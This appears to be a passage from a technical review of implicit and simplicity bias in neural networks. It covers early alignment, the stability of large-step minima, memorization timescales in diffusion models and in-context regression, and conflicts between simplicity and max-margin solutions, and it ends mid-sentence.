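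The sample size is a more serious limitation. For inputs with 1,000 coordinates, $d^3$ is a billion, and the experiment with $d = 10$ gives no reason to think that far fewer examples would be enough. Boursier and Flammarion note that diffusion models seem to stop interpolating with far fewer examples relative to their dimension, and suggest that the dependence on $d$ may differ in other architectures.

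Networks using GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, stopped interpolating with even fewer examples. The loss of directions that traps the network is specific to ReLU and its leaky variant, and for smooth activations the theory predicts that an infinitely wide network should interpolate once it converges. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that noise is harder to fit with GeLU because it is almost linear near zero, where the small initial weights place its inputs. They also note that nobody knows how wide a network must be for the infinite-width result to apply. Both points are reasonable, but something other than the proven mechanism must still hold the GeLU networks back. These runs show that the behaviour is more general than the theorem, and they are some evidence against early alignment in ReLU units being its only cause.

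### Large steps as a rival explanation

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to interpolate to the size of the training steps in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024). Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa e^2$, where $e$ is the distance from the minimum and $\kappa$ is the curvature. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies $e$ by $1 - \eta\kappa$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 250$, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most $2/\eta$, which is 200 in this example.

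They then show that exact fits to noisy labels are too sharp to be stable unless the step size is very small. Their example has $n$ evenly spaced inputs in one dimension and labels that are pure noise of typical size $\sigma$. Neighbouring inputs are about $1/n$ apart and their labels differ by about $\sigma$, so any function through all the points has slopes of order $\sigma n$. The slope changes by a similar amount at the majority of the points, for a total change of order $\sigma n^2$. But for a stable exact fit, a weighted version of this total cannot exceed $1/\eta - 1/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When $n$ is large, a stable exact fit therefore requires a step size of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, so doubling the number of examples cuts the permitted step by a factor of four, regardless of the network's width.

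The solutions that remain are smooth functions with few kinks, and larger step sizes favour smoother ones. Qiao and colleagues prove that, away from the edges of the data, these solutions have a mean squared error of order $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ at best for kernel methods. The proof assumes that training reaches a stable solution with a training loss no higher than that of the true function, which they observed in experiments but did not prove. Their theorem rules out some solutions, whereas Boursier and Flammarion's follows training to the solution it reaches.

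Qiao and colleagues call the effect an implicit bias, although it operates where the network does not interpolate. This usage conflicts with Boursier and Flammarion's distinction between implicit bias and simplicity bias, even though both papers describe networks that learn a simpler function instead of an exact fit.

Reducing the step size can help distinguish the two explanations. If instability keeps the network away from exact fits, small enough steps should allow it to reach them, but if the network is at a local minimum, smaller steps should make no difference. Boursier and Flammarion tested this by restarting from the end of a run with 8,000 examples and reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815.

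This rules out the possibility that large steps kept pushing the network away from a nearby point with lower loss. It is weaker evidence that no slow path to lower loss exists, because the restart added only about 3,300 units of equivalent gradient-flow time (steps multiplied by step size) to the original 80,000. A second run, from scratch with a step size of 0.001, is more informative. It raised the permitted curvature from 200 to 2,000, and the network still ended at the OLS solution. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that the two explanations are complementary, and that it is an open question which one applies to larger models.

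The step-size explanation also weakens in higher dimensions. In one dimension, a ReLU unit is active on everything to one side of its kink, so it cannot single out a point in the middle of the data. In many dimensions, a flat cut can separate one or a few points from all the others. A unit that is active on so few examples barely affects the average loss, so it can have large weights without creating much curvature. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this "neural shattering" in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025). In one of their experiments, training with large steps alone gave a mean squared error of about 1.1, while a penalty on large weights brought it down to about 0.055.

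Liang and colleagues prove that stable solutions still generalize in the limit of infinite data, but that in the worst case their error falls no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes at least 8 times as much data in five dimensions and about 45 times as much in ten, whereas OLS needs only twice as much in either. The bound applies to the hardest target functions, so it does not contradict the good results on linear rules, but it means that stability alone cannot explain them. Stability may not even rule out exact fits in higher dimensions, since *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) analyzes flat networks that interpolate data on the unit sphere.

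### When alignment does harm

Boursier and Flammarion presented the V-shaped example in 2024 as a drawback of early alignment. If the V is the true pattern, a constant prediction of 0.7 misses it, and the network has failed to learn three points that two units could fit. A year later they presented the same mechanism as an advantage, because the true rule was linear and everything the network failed to fit was noise. The mechanism works the same way whether the network misses a real pattern or noise. The V example also had only three points, yet the network stopped short of fitting them all, which shows that the number of examples matters only indirectly, through the directions it leaves open.

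Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, describe another problem, which arises when the initial weights are too small. They study classification with the logistic loss, where early alignment turns the neurons toward the average of the training examples in each class. That average differs from the true class mean because the sample is finite. If each example is the true mean, of length 1, plus noise of size $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates, the angle $\phi$ between the average of $n$ examples and the true mean satisfies roughly $\tan\phi = s\sqrt{d/n}$. For $s = 0.2$ and $d = 100$, this is about 27 degrees with 16 examples and 3 degrees with 1,600.

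The smaller the initial weights, the more closely the classifier follows the sample average, including its error. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. Larger initial weights let the classifier move away from the sample average, possibly toward the true mean but also toward the peculiarities of individual examples. Their bound on the excess error has one term for each effect, and the best initialization scale is intermediate.

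They found the same pattern in image classifiers when they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A smaller constant has the same effect as smaller initial weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network's best test accuracy rose from 53.6% with the default constant of 1 to 59.8% with 1/16, then fell when the constant was made even smaller. So the default gave too little alignment, and the six-point gain came from increasing it.

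All these classifiers reached more than 99% training accuracy, so over-alignment concerns which classifier the network has found when training stops at a given loss, not whether it stops short of an exact fit. At that point, the classifier is still far from completing its slow turn toward the max-margin direction. Over-alignment also stops being harmful when data are plentiful, because the sample average then approaches the true mean and the best initialization scale in Yeom and colleagues' analysis tends to zero.

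## Do diffusion models and in-context learners stop short, or are they only slow?

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem covers two-layer networks and a linear rule, but they offer it as a simple model of two things large networks do in practice. Diffusion models generate new images even when they could memorize their training images, and transformers, the networks behind language models, learn new tasks from examples in a prompt even when they could memorize their training tasks. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that both result from "convergence to a local minimum" rather than early stopping, although their conclusion leaves the cause open. Longer training would change nothing if they are right, but if these networks are only slow, it would eventually make them memorize, which matters to anyone whose photographs or writing are in the training data.

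### What a diffusion model learns to predict

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, the network receives a training image with random noise of a known strength $\sigma$ added to it, and estimates the original. The training loss is the average squared error of these estimates over all training images, noise levels and possible draws of the noise.

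Under squared error, the best guess is the average of all the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is. The only candidates are the $n$ training images $x_i$, so for a noisy image $z$ the exact minimum of the loss is

$$\hat{x}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(z)\, x_i, \qquad p_i(z) \propto e^{-\|z - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. When the noise is weak, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight, so the last steps of generation pull every sample onto a training image.

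Suppose the training set consists of just two numbers, −1 and 1, which came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula then gives $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$, while the best guess for the whole distribution is $z/(1+\sigma^2)$. For the noisy input $z = 0.3$, the two compare as follows:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Exact minimum of the training loss | Best guess for the whole distribution |
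|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The exact minimum and the better guess hardly differ when the noise is strong. When the noise is weak, the exact minimum moves 0.3 all the way to the training point at 1, while the better guess barely moves it.

Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model's training loss never reaches zero, because nobody can guess random noise exactly. An exact fit therefore has to mean the lowest attainable loss. Only one function attains it, because the noise can carry a training image to any point, so the loss constrains the function everywhere. In ordinary regression, many functions can share the lowest loss, and an implicit bias in the narrow sense determines which of them training finds. Here there is no such selection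 to make. The single best function produces copies of the training images, so a model that fits exactly cannot generate new ones, and benign overfitting is impossible, at least until the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

### How long memorization takes

Marion and Wu credit Yoon and colleagues (2023) and Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that diffusion models memorize small training sets but generate new images when the training set is large enough. Boursier and Flammarion interpret this as an optimization threshold. But we can't tell from the transition alone whether the networks with more data were trapped, needed more training, or had too few parameters to memorize so many images.

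In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training set size and training time. They trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network, on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images that is roughly 300,000 steps, which leaves a window of about 200,000 steps in which the network generates good images without copying. These figures imply that there is no such window below about 330 images.

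How often a network sees an image does not alone determine when the network memorizes it. Bonnaire and colleagues usually used a batch size of 512, at which 300 steps per image means about 150,000 passes through the data, whatever the size of the training set, so repetition alone could have explained the timing. To test this, they used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The time to memorize still grew in proportion to the number of images.

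The least-squares formula for the order of learning suggests why, since the time to learn a feature is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the feature's mean square over the training data. A feature that all faces share has about the same $\lambda$ however many faces are in the training set. If a feature is active only very close to one of the $n$ training images, its $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$, so the time to learn it is proportional to $n$. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, make this argument for kernel regression, where the part of the solution specific to the training set is confined to small regions around the training images and, in each region, points towards that image. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same two timescales for a network whose first layer stays fixed at random values.

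These calculations can't rule out a trap in real networks, because in both models the loss has no local minima apart from the global one. The stronger evidence is that real networks do eventually memorize. Favero and colleagues trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. All the networks eventually produced copies of training images, and by the end of training the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. Memorization again began after a time roughly proportional to the number of images. They found the same proportionality when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and when they trained a diffusion model for text on 64 to 1,024 passages.

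In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces each and had both generate images from the same noise. For a long time the two produced almost identical faces. Later their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own training set. The networks had first found a shared solution that depended on faces in general. That solution was not a local minimum, because training continued past it.

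How much a network learns before it memorizes depends on whether learning or memorization is faster. Favero and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on an artificial language with a hierarchy of grammar rules. With a moderate number of training sentences, the model had learned only the lowest levels of the grammar when memorization began. With more sentences, it learned the whole grammar before it began to memorize.

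### Large training sets and large steps

None of this shows what would happen with a training set much larger than 16,384 images. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network on 32,768 faces for 11 million steps, and its loss on new images stayed close to its training loss. But by the rule of 300 steps per image, the first copies would appear at about 9.8 million steps, so the run was barely long enough to test it.

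It is also unclear whether that network was large enough to memorize its data. The 32,768 images contain about 34 million pixel values, and the network has 4 million parameters. This comparison is crude because images are compressible, but Bonnaire and colleagues expect that there is a dataset size beyond which a given network never memorizes, because it cannot represent the exact minimum of the training loss. Such a network generalizes because it is too small to overfit, whereas Boursier and Flammarion's theorem is about networks that are large enough to do so.

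Step size is a better candidate for what makes diffusion models stop short. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) applies Qiao and colleagues' stability argument to diffusion models, where the exact minimum is very sharp when the noise is weak. In its small experiments, training with larger steps ended in flatter regions, and the learned function approached the exact minimum as the step size fell. A large step size would therefore keep a network from memorizing however long it trained. Bonnaire and colleagues accept that step size plays a part but doubt that it is the main cause, because models shift from copying to producing new images as the number of training images grows, even when the step size and architecture stay the same.

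Marion and Wu tested these predictions together on CIFAR-10, varying the number of images, the size of the network (3 to 201 million parameters), the batch size and the step size. The time before memorization was again proportional to the number of images. Larger networks memorized sooner but also produced better images before they did. Larger steps delayed memorization, after adjusting for the greater distance each step covers, and also improved the best images. This improvement came in the middle of training, whereas the stability argument is about where training ends.

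Marion and Wu found that, for batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorization. This would mean that memorization depends on the number of passes through the data, which is hard to reconcile with the full-batch experiment. Marion and Wu used the Adam optimizer, while Bonnaire and colleagues mostly used SGD with larger batches, so the two results may hold in different settings.

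Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models do not memorize because training ends long before they would. The arithmetic supports this view. Even if a network needed only a thousandth of Bonnaire and colleagues' 300 steps per image, a billion images would take 300 million steps. But Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and similar systems reproduced some of their training images. The least-squares argument allows for such exceptions, because an image that occurs 100 times in the training set has a $\lambda$ about 100 times as large, so the network should memorize it in about a hundredth as many steps.

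Marion and Wu think the open question is what a network learns before it memorizes. In their experiments, the distance between the distributions of generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, whether they measured it against the training images or new ones. They had expected it to fall steadily until memorization began. They could not explain this double descent and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. It shows that a network that hasn't started copying may still be far from the true distribution, so the period before memorization is not just a steady approach to one simple function.

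The evidence suggests that diffusion models are only slow. Networks with enough capacity to memorize first learn a solution that generalizes, then leave it after a time that can be predicted from the number of training images. Large steps can prevent training from reaching the exact minimum through the mechanism Qiao and colleagues describe, but this effect disappears when the steps are small enough. These experiments show no sign of a local minimum like the one in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem.

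### In-context regression

The case for a local minimum is stronger for in-context learning. Boursier and Flammarion base it on learning curves from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), where Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on a task simple enough that the best possible predictions are known.

Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. The transformer receives a sequence of up to 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where $y_k = w \cdot x_k$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and predicts each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. Every sequence has new inputs and new noise, but $w$ always comes from a fixed list of $M$ tasks, which the experimenters drew from a normal distribution before training.

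The lowest training loss belongs to a predictor that knows the list. It estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the $M$ tasks, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{j<k} (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

for task $w_i$. This is the diffusion formula with tasks in place of images, and again only one function attains the lowest loss. The alternative is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on long weight vectors. It ignores the list and is the best predictor for new tasks from the same normal distribution.

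In a one-dimensional version, suppose the list contains only $w = -1$ and $w = 1$, and the prompt comes from a new task with $w = 0.2$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$, the memorizing predictor estimates $w$ as 0.66 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.16. After five such examples, the memorizing predictor's estimate rises to 0.999, because it puts more weight on the wrong task, $w = 1$, as examples accumulate. Ridge regression's estimate rises to 0.19.

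With up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. With more, it moved towards ridge regression, which left its training loss higher than it could have been. They then increased the amount of training on the same list of tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), this favoured memorization, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it unexpectedly brought the transformer closer to ridge regression.

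To check whether the networks above the threshold were merely undertrained, they trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. The threshold did not move. For most lists of $M \le 2^{10}$ tasks, the network came closest to ridge regression after a time that grew like $M^{0.47}$, then turned towards memorization. At that rate, quadrupling the number of tasks should less than double the time before the turn. But for longer lists, the network did not turn towards memorization within 2 million steps.

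Boursier and Flammarion cite these curves, which suggest that something changes near the threshold. Raventós and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of a network trained on a long list of tasks and those of one trained on unlimited tasks, and found no substantial rise. When the list was short, they found a high barrier in the loss. So the networks trained on long lists had reached much the same solution as the one trained on unlimited tasks. That solution may still not be a local minimum of the loss on a finite list, because the loss could slope gently down from it.

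The training schedule also makes the curves harder to interpret. Raventós and colleagues lowered the step size over the second half of each run, which slows a network down whatever solution it has reached. They acknowledge this limitation. Under such a schedule, a network that is still drifting slowly towards memorization can look the same as one that has stopped.

The two thresholds also grow at different rates with the dimension of the problem, which is another reason to be cautious. The task-diversity threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. The sample size in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem grows faster, like $d^3 \log d$. One threshold counts tasks and the other counts examples, so they aren't directly comparable, but the comparison doesn't support a shared mechanism.

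### General solutions that do not last

Panwar and colleagues (2024) noticed that, for intermediate numbers of training tasks, a transformer can learn ridge regression and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. With 16 to 128 training tasks, their networks' error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks memorized the training tasks. With 362 or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

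Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a shifting balance between loss and complexity, which they borrow from the theory of Bayesian inference. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss lower by $\delta$ and a complexity higher by $c$, where complexity is roughly the number of parameters a solution really uses. With $n$ examples, the theory prefers the memorizing solution once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{c}{\delta}$$

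For $c = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this happens at about 117,000 examples. A longer list brings the two solutions closer in loss, and if $\delta$ falls to 0.001, the change doesn't happen until about 1.4 million examples. Their measurements support both parts of the explanation. With more tasks, the loss gap shrank and the complexity of the memorizing networks rose, though the complexity levelled off above 32 tasks.

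The theory doesn't explain why ridge regression persists above the threshold. However small $\delta$ is, $n/\log n$ eventually exceeds $c/\delta$, so the network should always stop using ridge regression in the end. Carroll and colleagues leave open why it didn't, but list several possible reasons: too little training, too little capacity, a loss of the network's ability to change, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. A shortage of storage seems unlikely, because their network has 2.65 million parameters and a list of 362 tasks contains 2,896 numbers. But the network would also have to compare each prompt with every task on the list, which may be harder than storing them.

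Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade into a formula with numbers. After $N$ training steps, they set the log-odds of the memorizing predictor over the general one to

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is than the general predictor's, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. Complexity is estimated from the size of the smallest file that standard compression programs can make from a predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor needs the whole task list, so its file grows with the list, while the general predictor's does not. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third constant inside $\Delta K$, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

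Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, and a longer list doubled $\Delta K$ and halved $\Delta L$, the wait would be 16 times as long. In the experiments, the time did grow faster than the number of tasks. With only three fitted constants, the formula reproduced the networks' predictions very closely on in-context regression and two other tasks. However, it assumes a preference for simple predictors, so its success cannot explain where that preference comes from.

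On this account, a threshold can appear without any trap, because the wait soon exceeds the length of any practical run. In a task where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorization even with many different urns. They say this disagrees with Raventós and colleagues, who saw only movement towards the general solution above their threshold. The tasks differ, so the drift doesn't directly refute that result. Wurgaft and colleagues add that the waiting time can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. Lowering the step size during training made their networks follow the predicted path to memorization more closely. This effect seemed to fade as training went on, so the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicts.

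### A waiting time that diverges

If networks are only slow, the time they take to memorize the tasks should grow with the number of tasks but stay finite. If there is a number of tasks beyond which they never memorize, that time should rise steeply as the number of tasks approaches it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured this time for two-layer transformers that learn from a fixed set of $K$ ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can either memorize the chains and identify which one it is seeing, or estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt.

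With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized without learning the general method, but with more they learned it first. Gibson and colleagues show that this lower boundary depends on the speed of each process. The boundary roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general method without changing the architecture, and it rose tenfold when they gave the network a hint that made memorization faster.

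The wait between the two solutions grew roughly like $(K^* - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K^*$ is a critical value estimated at about 7,000. Under this law, going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 makes the wait 25 times as long. If the wait were proportional to the number of chains, as it is to the number of images in diffusion models, it would be only 1.8 times as long. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks had memorized, gave a critical value of about 5,000.

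This is the most direct evidence that an in-context learner can keep the general solution forever. It is still an extrapolation, since no one can train a network forever, and Gibson and colleagues call the upper boundary a hypothesis. But they propose that the cause is a lack of capacity. The network must compress the chain's identity into a limited internal vector and then recover the transition probabilities from it. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that recovers the probabilities lowered the critical number tenfold. Seven thousand chains with 90 free probabilities each amount to 630,000 numbers, which is a lot for a two-layer network whose internal vectors have 64 entries.

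So here too, the networks that never memorize may be unable to. Gibson and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with diffusion models, where one limit depends on training time and another on network size. For in-context regression, the threshold doesn't change with longer training, which suggests that the networks stop short. But the transient solutions and the rapidly growing waits show that slowness could produce much the same curves. Boursier and Flammarion's local minimum remains possible above the threshold, but the experiments don't establish it.

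### What this means for "simplicity bias"

Simplicity bias in diffusion models mostly resembles what the older studies of learning order found. It is a phase that ends if training continues, but here the phase gets longer with more data, so users of large models rarely see its end. Bonnaire and colleagues call the effect both an "implicit bias" and "implicit dynamical regularization". Ending training during this phase is regularization by Belkin and colleagues' standard.

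Drawing the line by regime is still useful here. In each setting, a single function has the lowest loss, so the choice among exact fits cannot explain why a network generates new images or solves new tasks. The explanation must be how the network approaches that function or what keeps it from getting there. Boursier and Flammarion's phrase "in absence of interpolation" covers both, so it can describe a network that has settled on a simple function, one that needs more time, or one that is too small to do anything else.

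Studies of in-context learning also define "simplicity" more precisely than usual. Carroll and colleagues measure the complexity of the trained weights, and Wurgaft and colleagues measure the length of a program that makes the same predictions. With enough tasks, ridge regression is simpler than memorization by both measures. With very few tasks, Carroll and colleagues find that the memorizing network is less complex and has lower loss, so training leads directly to it. A preference for simple functions can therefore favour memorization when there are few tasks.

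## Can a preference for simple functions and a preference for large margins conflict?

Many classifiers can fit separable data exactly, so a preference for simple functions and a preference for large margins can both influence which one training selects. Chang and Khanna treated the max-margin result as a form of simplicity bias, which holds only when both preferences favor the same classifier. Lyu, Li and colleagues studied both preferences in one model in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) and found that they agree on some data sets and conflict on others.

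The model is a two-layer network, $f(x) = \sum_k a_k\, \phi(w_k \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is the Leaky ReLU, which equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $\alpha z$ for negative $z$, with $0 < \alpha < 1$. It is trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss, using data that a straight boundary can separate. "Simple" here means having a straight decision boundary. The margin is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the training examples, divided by the squared length of the network's weights.

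### Symmetric data

Suppose that for every example $x$ with label $y$, the data also contain $-x$ with label $-y$. Then every network with the largest possible margin computes a linear function. To see why, take any network $f$ and replace each neuron $(a, w)$ with the pair $(a, w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-a, -w)/\sqrt{2}$. The total squared length of the weights stays the same, and the new network computes

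$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(-x)\big) = \tfrac{1 + \alpha}{2} \sum_k a_k\, w_k \cdot x$$

This is linear because $\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1 + \alpha) z$. On each example, $y\,g(x)$ is the average of $f$'s margins on $x$ and on its mirror image. An average is never below the smaller of two numbers, so $g$ has at least as large a margin as $f$. For example, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and the inputs 1 and −1, a single neuron of total length 1 outputs 0.5 and −0.25, for a margin of 0.25. The pair that replaces it outputs 0.375 and −0.375. Lyu and colleagues complete the proof by showing that any network with the largest margin must be linear.

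Gradient flow finds this classifier if the initial weights are small enough and at least one neuron starts on each side. As in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, symmetry makes all neurons turn toward one direction or its opposite during early alignment, and the network then behaves like one with two neurons. Small initial weights matter because some symmetric data sets also have KKT points with bent boundaries and smaller margins.

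### Three points that create a conflict

Take any linearly separable data set, and let $w^*$ be the unit vector that defines its max-margin linear classifier. Let $w_\perp$ be a unit vector at right angles to it. Lyu and colleagues add three examples, all with label $+1$:

$$H w^*, \qquad \epsilon w^* + K w_\perp, \qquad \epsilon w^* - K w_\perp$$

Here $H$ and $K$ are large and $\epsilon$ is small. One added point lies deep inside the positive side, and the other two lie just inside it, far to the left and right. If these values are extreme enough and the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to $\tfrac12 \phi(w^* \cdot x)$, a single Leaky ReLU unit, with probability $1 - 2^{-m}$ for $m$ neurons. This unit has a straight decision boundary but not the largest available margin.

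A two-dimensional example illustrates how much margin the network can lose. Let the original data be (0, 1) with label $+1$ and (0, −1) with label $-1$, and let $\alpha = \tfrac12$, $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The single neuron, with weights of total length 1, outputs 0.05 at the two outlying points, so its margin is 0.05. A network can get a larger margin by giving some of that length to two more neurons, one pointing left and one pointing right, which raise the output at the outlying points and bend the boundary. The best division of length among the three neurons gives a margin of about 0.22.

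Training misses this solution because, if $H is large enough, the deep point dominates every neuron's gradient while the weights are small. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward $w^*$. Those with negative output weights turn the opposite way, where the leak passes on only a fraction $\alpha$ of the deep point's signal. They therefore grow more slowly and are still negligible when the positive neurons reach full size. After that, no neuron points left or right. A similar loss of directions traps the network on Boursier and Flammarion's V-shaped data, but here the remaining neurons can still classify every example correctly, so the loss goes to zero.

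A network that fits all its training data can therefore end up with the simpler function instead of the one with the largest margin. This is consistent with the theory of late training, which guarantees only that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point, and the single-unit solution is such a point. That solution also has the largest margin of any classifier with a straight boundary on the enlarged data set, so only classifiers with bent boundaries can have larger margins. The three added points are contrived, but the construction works on any separable data set, so the agreement on symmetric data depends on the symmetry, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee it in general.

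### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues had reported a similar conflict a year earlier, in an experiment that later work often revisits. They stacked MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to form single images. One class paired a zero with an automobile, and the other paired a one with a truck. They trained on 50,000 of these images and tested on 10,000. Either half of the image is enough to predict the label. GoogLeNet, one of four convolutional networks in the study, reached 95.4% accuracy on the corresponding task with photographs alone.

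All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the joined images by using only the digits. As on the synthetic data, randomizing the complex feature (here, the photographs) hardly changed the networks' outputs, while randomizing the digits made the outputs unrelated to the labels. A classifier that used both halves would have been harder to fool, since an attacker would have had to change both. In the small perturbation that most reliably fooled one of the networks, 99.3% of the size was in the digit half.

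These networks fit their training labels, so simplicity bias also occurs when training reaches interpolation. Here it selects among the functions that fit the labels exactly, a role usually attributed to implicit bias.

It is less clear whether the experiment also shows that margin maximization fails. Shah and colleagues measure the margin as the distance from an image to the decision boundary, while the theorems for networks use the output relative to the length of the weights. A network's margin can be small by one measure and large by the other. Shah and colleagues' theorem, for a data set with one linear feature and one that requires a bent boundary, covers only a constant number of training steps with the hinge loss. That loss is zero once every output exceeds 1, so there is no long final phase in which the margin could grow.

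Another of their experiments used synthetic data in which a simple, linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicted it perfectly but required a boundary with several pieces. Networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples but got only about 95% of the test examples right. They were still using the linear feature and had apparently memorized most of the exceptions. When the experimenters removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on test data.

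Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also studies the joined images and finds a way to make a network use the photographs. He trains a small four-layer network repeatedly on the same data. After each round, he takes the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix (those with the largest singular values) and blocks them in all later rounds. To see which half of each image a network relies on, he swaps either the digits or the photographs between the classes and keeps the labels unchanged.

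In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced errors on nearly every image, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 70%. Training error was close to zero in every round, so gradient descent can reach exact fits that use the photographs, but it doesn't do so while the digits are available. Yunis's pictures of the first layer suggest that the network began using the photographs once the blocking had destroyed most of the digit signal, and its error on ordinary new images rose as it did. The method also didn't carry over to larger networks. When he trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested their features on CIFAR-100, blocking gave 30.4% accuracy, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

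### Two explanations of shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, like the grass in most photographs of cows. Shah and colleagues suggested that shortcuts are simple features, so a network biased toward simplicity will rely on the grass rather than the cow. Margin maximization offers another explanation for why networks rely on shortcuts, and it applies even when the better feature is just as simple.

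Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, deliberately used an easy task, in which a straight boundary through the reliable features separates the classes perfectly and the shortcut is right for most but not all examples. A linear classifier can still rely on the shortcut, because a large group of examples is more likely than a small one to include difficult examples close to the boundary.

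Suppose that, with each feature multiplied by the label, the closest majority example has a reliable feature of 1 and a shortcut of 1, and the closest minority example has 3 and −1. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature needs weights (1, 0) to give both examples an output of at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give both an output of 1 with a length of 0.71 instead of 1, so they have the larger margin. But a new example with a reliable feature of 1 and a shortcut of −1 gets an output of zero, so the classifier can only guess. If the closest minority example had also had a reliable feature of 1, the max-margin classifier would have ignored the shortcut.

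Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio $r$ between the weight length that the reliable features need to fit the minority alone and the length they need to fit everyone. When the shortcut takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, the max-margin classifier's weight on it satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The weight is at least 0.8 when $r$ is 0.01 and at most 0.11 when $r$ is 0.9. In the experiments, $r$ shrank as the minority got smaller.

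They also describe a statistical skew, which affects gradient descent even when the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Suppose the reliable feature always equals the label and the shortcut equals it with probability $p$. Under gradient flow from zero on the average exponential loss, the weights are

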